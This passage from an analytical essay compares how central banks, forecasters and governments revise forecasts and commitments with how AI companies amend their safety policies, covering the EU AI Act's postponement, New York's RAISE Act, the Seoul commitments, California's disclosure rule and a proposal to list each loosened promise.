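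In a second experiment, Falk and Zimmermann asked 54 students to estimate the number of peas in a bowl, which held 3,000. About half gave the experimenter a first estimate, which they were free to change later, while the others only looked at the bowl. All of them then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615, and that such averages are often close to the truth. Of the students who had not given a first estimate, 54% finished within 300 of the earlier group's average, compared with 28% of those who had. The students who had given a first estimate ended up about 500 peas further from the right answer, and earned less as a result.

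These were small experiments with students at one university, but they support the prediction that forecasters will be slow to revise forecasts they have published. A forecaster who has publicly predicted "2027" is like the student who has already written down a number. If readers treat an unchanging forecast as a sign of expertise, they will favour forecasters who ignore good evidence.

The number of peas in a bowl stays the same, though, while AI forecasters receive new evidence every few months. Falk and Zimmermann note that when everyone knows circumstances have changed, sticking to an old answer can look rigid or even stupid. People who change their minds therefore try to show that circumstances changed first. This may help explain why the press treated the November 2026 revision of *AI 2027*, which rested on new evidence from METR, differently from the January one.

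Concern for reputation can also make people change their minds too much. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, built a mathematical model of a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to appear quick to learn. Capable managers get better information, so they have reason to act on it boldly. New managers who want to look capable therefore act too strongly on what they have just learned. Later, they become too reluctant to change course, because a large change would suggest that their earlier information had been poor.

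If forecasters behave like these managers, newcomers will make dramatic revisions and established forecasters will make timid ones. Kokotajlo's early forecasts partly fit this pattern. His predicted date moved by about 20 years during 2020 and by no more than three in the following four years. But in 2025 and 2026, when he was far better known, he reversed direction twice and published his reasons, contrary to the model's prediction. He may value a reputation for admitting errors more than one for consistency. The model also assumes that managers are judged on their ability to learn, while many readers judge AI forecasters mainly by whether they share the forecaster's views.

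### Central banks' guidance on interest rates

Central banks often make statements that can be read as either a forecast or a promise. When a bank says that interest rates will stay low for two years, it may be predicting what the economy will require or committing itself to keeping rates low. Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans and colleagues named the two kinds of guidance in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). "Delphic" guidance, after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response. "Odyssean" guidance publicly commits the bank to a future action, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast. According to Habryka, Anthropic employees used the same image for their safety policy.

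The two readings can have opposite effects. Suppose a central bank has already cut its rate to zero in a slump. It can still encourage people to borrow and spend now if they believe its promise to keep the rate at zero even after the economy recovers. The promise is valuable because higher rates would suit the recovered economy better, so the bank will be tempted to break it. But if people hear the same statement as a forecast, they learn that the bank expects a long slump, and they may spend less.

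Campbell and colleagues found signs of the second reading in the United States. When the Federal Reserve's statements pointed to higher interest rates than investors had expected, private forecasters tended to lower their predictions of unemployment. A commitment to higher rates should have made them expect more unemployment, so they seem to have taken the statements as good news about the economy.

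In August 2013, the Bank of England made something very close to an if-then commitment. It said it would not consider raising its interest rate until unemployment had fallen to 7%, subject to conditions on inflation and financial stability. Its forecast that this would take about three years was badly wrong, as official figures showed unemployment below 7% after eight months. In February 2014, with the threshold almost reached, the Bank replaced it with broader guidance that any rises would be gradual. The Bank still kept its original commitment, since 7% was only the point at which it would start to consider a rise, and it did not raise the rate until November 2017.

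The Bank's revisions still damaged its reputation for reliability. In June 2014, a member of parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend" after its governor, Mark Carney, changed his signals about when interest rates might rise. The MP was criticizing a changed forecast in the language people use for a broken promise.

In 2021 Australia's central bank repeatedly said that it did not expect the conditions for a rate rise to be met until 2024 at the earliest. This was a conditional forecast, but many people understood it as a promise, and some took out mortgages because of it. Inflation then rose quickly, and the bank began raising rates in May 2022. That November its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had acted on what the bank had said.

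The borrowers had made an expensive decision because of the statement, so they were harmed much like someone who relies on a broken promise. The bank had stated its condition throughout, but this did little to protect the bank or the borrowers once the date had become better known than the condition. Many readers similarly overlooked the qualifications to *AI 2027* and to Anthropic's pledge.

These episodes support the prediction that drafting will be vague. The Bank of England replaced a number with adjectives once the number became awkward, as Google DeepMind did when it dropped "2x" from its threshold for accelerated AI research. The episodes also suggest that a company could remedy this by stating, in any sentence about its future conduct, whether it is making a prediction or a promise, and what would release it from the promise.

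A central bank is much easier to check than an AI company. Its interest rate is public, investors react to its statements within minutes, and it makes no profit from breaking its word. Government statisticians determined when unemployment had reached the Bank of England's 7% threshold, whereas AI companies usually judge for themselves whether their thresholds have been met.

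## How governments postpone duties and regulate amendments

Governments write dates for AI safeguards into law and, like companies, sometimes postpone those dates. They also receive companies' pledges, and several have begun to regulate how a company may amend its safety policy.

### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places some of its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, or AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed when these duties start. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and the website itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* list the old and new dates.

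| Duty | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay in its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs. Technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were all late, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

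The EU was responsible for part of this delay. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance on which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed for that guidance, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A company that postponed a safeguard because its own staff had not finished the instructions would get little sympathy. But the companies subject to the high-risk rules did not cause the delay in the guidance, and it would have been harsh to hold them to rules that nobody had yet explained.

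None of the recitals justifies the delay by citing a changed forecast of AI capabilities. Such forecasts have limited relevance here, because a biased hiring tool can harm applicants whether or not AI is advancing quickly. But the Omnibus also tightens the law by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the recitals explain this ban by citing "technological and societal developments" since the original Act.

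The European Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, resembled an if-then commitment because it linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. A fixed date is easier to plan around, and nobody can delay the duties by working slowly on a standard. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies find hard to follow and amending the law a second time.

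### How people described the delay

Officials presented the delay as help for business. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the law's adoption, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and stressed legal certainty. One of Parliament's two lead negotiators said Europe needed to "make it easier to build AI", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The other, Michael McNamara, welcomed the agreement but talked mostly about the new ban.

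AI CERTs, a training company, reports that business federations also largely applauded the extra time. It says the technology trade association CCIA argued that companies need standards before audits begin.

Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. About a third of those who took part did not vote for it. Their votes do not show what they thought of the delay, because the package also contained the ban and many other changes.

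These are mostly the views of people who wanted the delay or would benefit from it. Job applicants and borrowers, whom the rules are meant to protect, will wait 16 months longer, and possibly much longer for some systems. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules begin, the Act's grace period lets it keep selling that type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 would have been covered under the old timetable, but may now be exempt for years.

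The law and the Council's statement also describe one change differently. The original Act gave existing systems no transition period before they had to mark AI-generated content, and the new law loosens this by giving them four months. The Council wrote that the law "reduces the grace period" from six months to three, presumably comparing the final law with an earlier draft. Someone who read only the Council's statement would think the EU had tightened the rule.

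Governments amend their commitments under constraints that companies lack. If Parliament and the member states had failed to agree before 2 August 2026, the original date would have stood. They debated the delay in public for about eight months, and the amending law sets out each change to the old text. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could remove the pledge to pause without outside consent or advance notice. This may be one reason people less often call a postponed law a broken promise. Early notice did not, however, help companies that had already paid to meet the original deadline.

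### New York's later start

New York also postponed an AI safety law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she set out her concerns in a memo, and the amended act closely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and that Hochul signed it on 27 March.

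The original act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or about 19 March 2026. The amendment postponed this to 1 January 2027, more than nine months later. By the 90-day count, the original date had already passed when Hochul signed the amendment.

The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives no reason alongside the new date. Its findings include a warning that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", which if anything supports starting sooner. The more likely reason for the delay is that the amended act gives much of the work to a new state office, which had to set up registration and incident reporting before companies could comply.

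New York's amendment also makes some changes easier to see than others. The act prints the old start date in brackets beside the new one, so anyone can see that it moved. But it changes the rules themselves by repealing the entire old article and inserting a new one, so readers must compare the two texts to find out which duties became weaker, as readers of Anthropic's version 3.0 had to.

### What companies promised in Seoul

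In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety policy by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each policy would describe how the company measures severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

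Under the promises reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies could change their approaches because the science was still developing, but they were to announce any change publicly and give their reasons. Governments had therefore accepted from the beginning that safety policies would change, and had asked only that companies be open about it.

The Midas Project found that most signatories were late with some part of the promise. Zhu dates xAI's first draft to 10 February, the day the French summit opened. Twelve developers had published policies by the end of 2025, but this does not mean that twelve of the original sixteen signatories kept their promise, because more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

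The promises were voluntary and carried no penalty, so a late company risked only bad publicity. xAI received some, more for missing a deadline it had set itself than for disappointing two governments. Its four unexplained revisions also seem to break the Seoul promise to give reasons for changes.

Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments. Its 2026 policy lets it continue in some cases where it cannot show that it has contained a catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop such a model at all. Anthropic could answer that the promise depended on thresholds each company set for itself, and that it has openly changed its approach and given reasons. The strength of that answer depends on whether the clause about changing approaches allowed companies to give up the promise or only to keep it in other ways. The second reading is more natural because the clause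 concerns how companies would meet the agreed outcomes.

Governments later turned parts of these voluntary practices into law. Williams and Freund describe company safety policies as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. New York's legislators wrote in the RAISE Act's findings that major developers already published such policies, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information.

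### Rules on how to amend

These three sets of rules let companies loosen their policies but regulate how they amend them. This is consistent with Karnofsky's point that a ban on loosening would lock in mistakes, and readers can still hold a company to account if they learn what changed and why.

California has the simplest rule. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety policy, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or complies with its policy, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

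California's 30-day deadline for publishing a change appears to run from the change itself, so the state does not require advance notice. If a developer loosened a rule on 1 March, released a model under the new rule on 2 March, and published the change on 31 March, outsiders would spend four weeks judging the release by a text that no longer applied. The developer would have to publish a report on the new model by the day of its release, including the steps it took under its policy, and a careful reader might notice that those steps did not match the published text.

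New York's act copies the 30-day rule almost word for word. If a developer violates the act, including by failing to follow its own policy, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Members of the public cannot sue under the act. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

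New York's law is not yet in force. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November and that large developers must register by 1 January. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

AI developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security requirements. As Zhu summarises them, a developer must assess its policy at least every 12 months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the policy changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. METR's (2025) outline of a policy that would satisfy the code includes a separate section for the changelog.

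The public may see less under the EU code than under California's law. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their policies, and only when publication is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office could therefore receive a detailed changelog that the employees, researchers and journalists who care most about a pledge never see.

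The legal duties also may not apply to a company's best-known safety policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. If only that document counts as its policy under California law, Anthropic could loosen its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without a legal duty to justify the change, though it has explained its major changes. Zhu found that the compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document. Readers therefore cannot check the changelog against the earlier texts.

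### A reason or a list

Zhu argues that governments have asked for the wrong thing by requiring a justification, because a company can explain why a policy changed without identifying the promises it loosened. Even the EU's changelog can describe changes in broad groups. Zhu proposes that developers also be required to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text.

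| Rule | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | New policy and a justification | The public | 30 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | New policy and a justification | The public | 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | New policy and a changelog saying how and why it changed | The AI Office | Five business days |
| Zhu's proposal | A list of every material change and its direction, in addition to existing duties | Anyone who can read the policy | Not specified |

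A developer that loosens 20 promises and strengthens five could justify the revision by writing that it made its policy more flexible because rigid rules had proved hard to apply. That explanation might be true and would probably satisfy California's rule. If the developer had to list each change, it would have to mark 20 of them "weaker", and an employee who had joined because of one of those promises could quickly find it.

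Some evidence suggests that a duty to justify changes is not enough. Zhu compared revisions made before and after California's law took effect. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of material changes in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones, so there is no sign that they became more open. However, so few revisions cannot show that the law had no effect, and the law may not apply to all of the developers or documents.

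A list would also make it riskier for a company to mislead. A claim that a company has "sharpened" its thresholds is too vague to be clearly false. If the company had to say whether each threshold was now stricter or looser, a wrong answer could count as a misleading statement under California law, although the law would protect a company that made an honest mistake.

Regulators could act on such lists with few new powers or procedures. The AI Office already receives each update from the developers that signed the code, so it can check whether a changelog is complete. New York's new office can consider further publication requirements and might be able to require a list without a new act. The lists would also help auditors. Zhu points out that an auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its latest policy will accept every unannounced loosening as the new standard.

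Requiring every large developer to publish a list might also put honest companies at less of a disadvantage. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that lists the promises it has loosened invites criticism that a secretive competitor avoids, much as the companies that admitted missing their emissions targets were the ones that drew media coverage. A requirement would remove the secretive competitor's advantage. It would also make companies announce the promises they had strengthened, which they now often fail to do.

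### Objections to a list

A company could obey such a rule in form only. Zhu gives the example of a developer that marks every edit in a long document and leaves readers to work out which ones matter, but still thinks a redline would satisfy the duty automatically. That is hard to reconcile with the proposal that companies state the direction of each change, since a redline shows which words changed but not whether the new ones are stricter. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings left the direction of two of the five material changes unclear. A better rule would require both a redline, so that no change is left out, and a short list of the changes that matter.

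Someone must also decide which changes matter. California's law does not define "material modification", and Zhu notes that the phrase refers to the policy as a whole. A company could make 20 small changes and judge that none altered the policy materially. Even with a definition for individual promises, people will disagree about whether a change loosens or tightens a promise. Meta's new rule for "high" risk models, for example, is looser in one respect and stricter in another. A third label for mixed changes, with a sentence of explanation, would be more useful than forcing a choice between "looser" and "stricter".

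Others may object that better disclosure would not stop bad amendments. Anthropic openly removed its pledge to pause, so a duty to justify or list changes would not have prevented the one that angered its critics most. People who think Anthropic broke a promise want companies to have a reason to keep their pledges, and disclosure provides one only if someone reacts to it. A government that wanted more could require notice before a loosened rule takes effect, so that employees and regulators could object while the old rule still applied. The law would need an exception for emergencies, when a company might have to change a rule before the notice period ended.

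The most serious risk of the listing duty is that companies would promise less. A developer with ten vague commitments would have far fewer lines to write whenever it revised its policy than one with 70 specific commitments. A developer could also move its specific promises into blog posts or internal documents that the duty did not cover. Listing the changes would take little work, since Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but the publicity might be a much greater burden.

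California's law limits this risk by requiring policies to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, so a developer cannot delete a topic. It can redact details to protect trade secrets or security if it describes and justifies the redactions where possible. The law does not set a minimum strength for most of what the developer promises. A developer could cover all ten topics by describing what it "may consider", which would leave very little for a later amendment to weaken.
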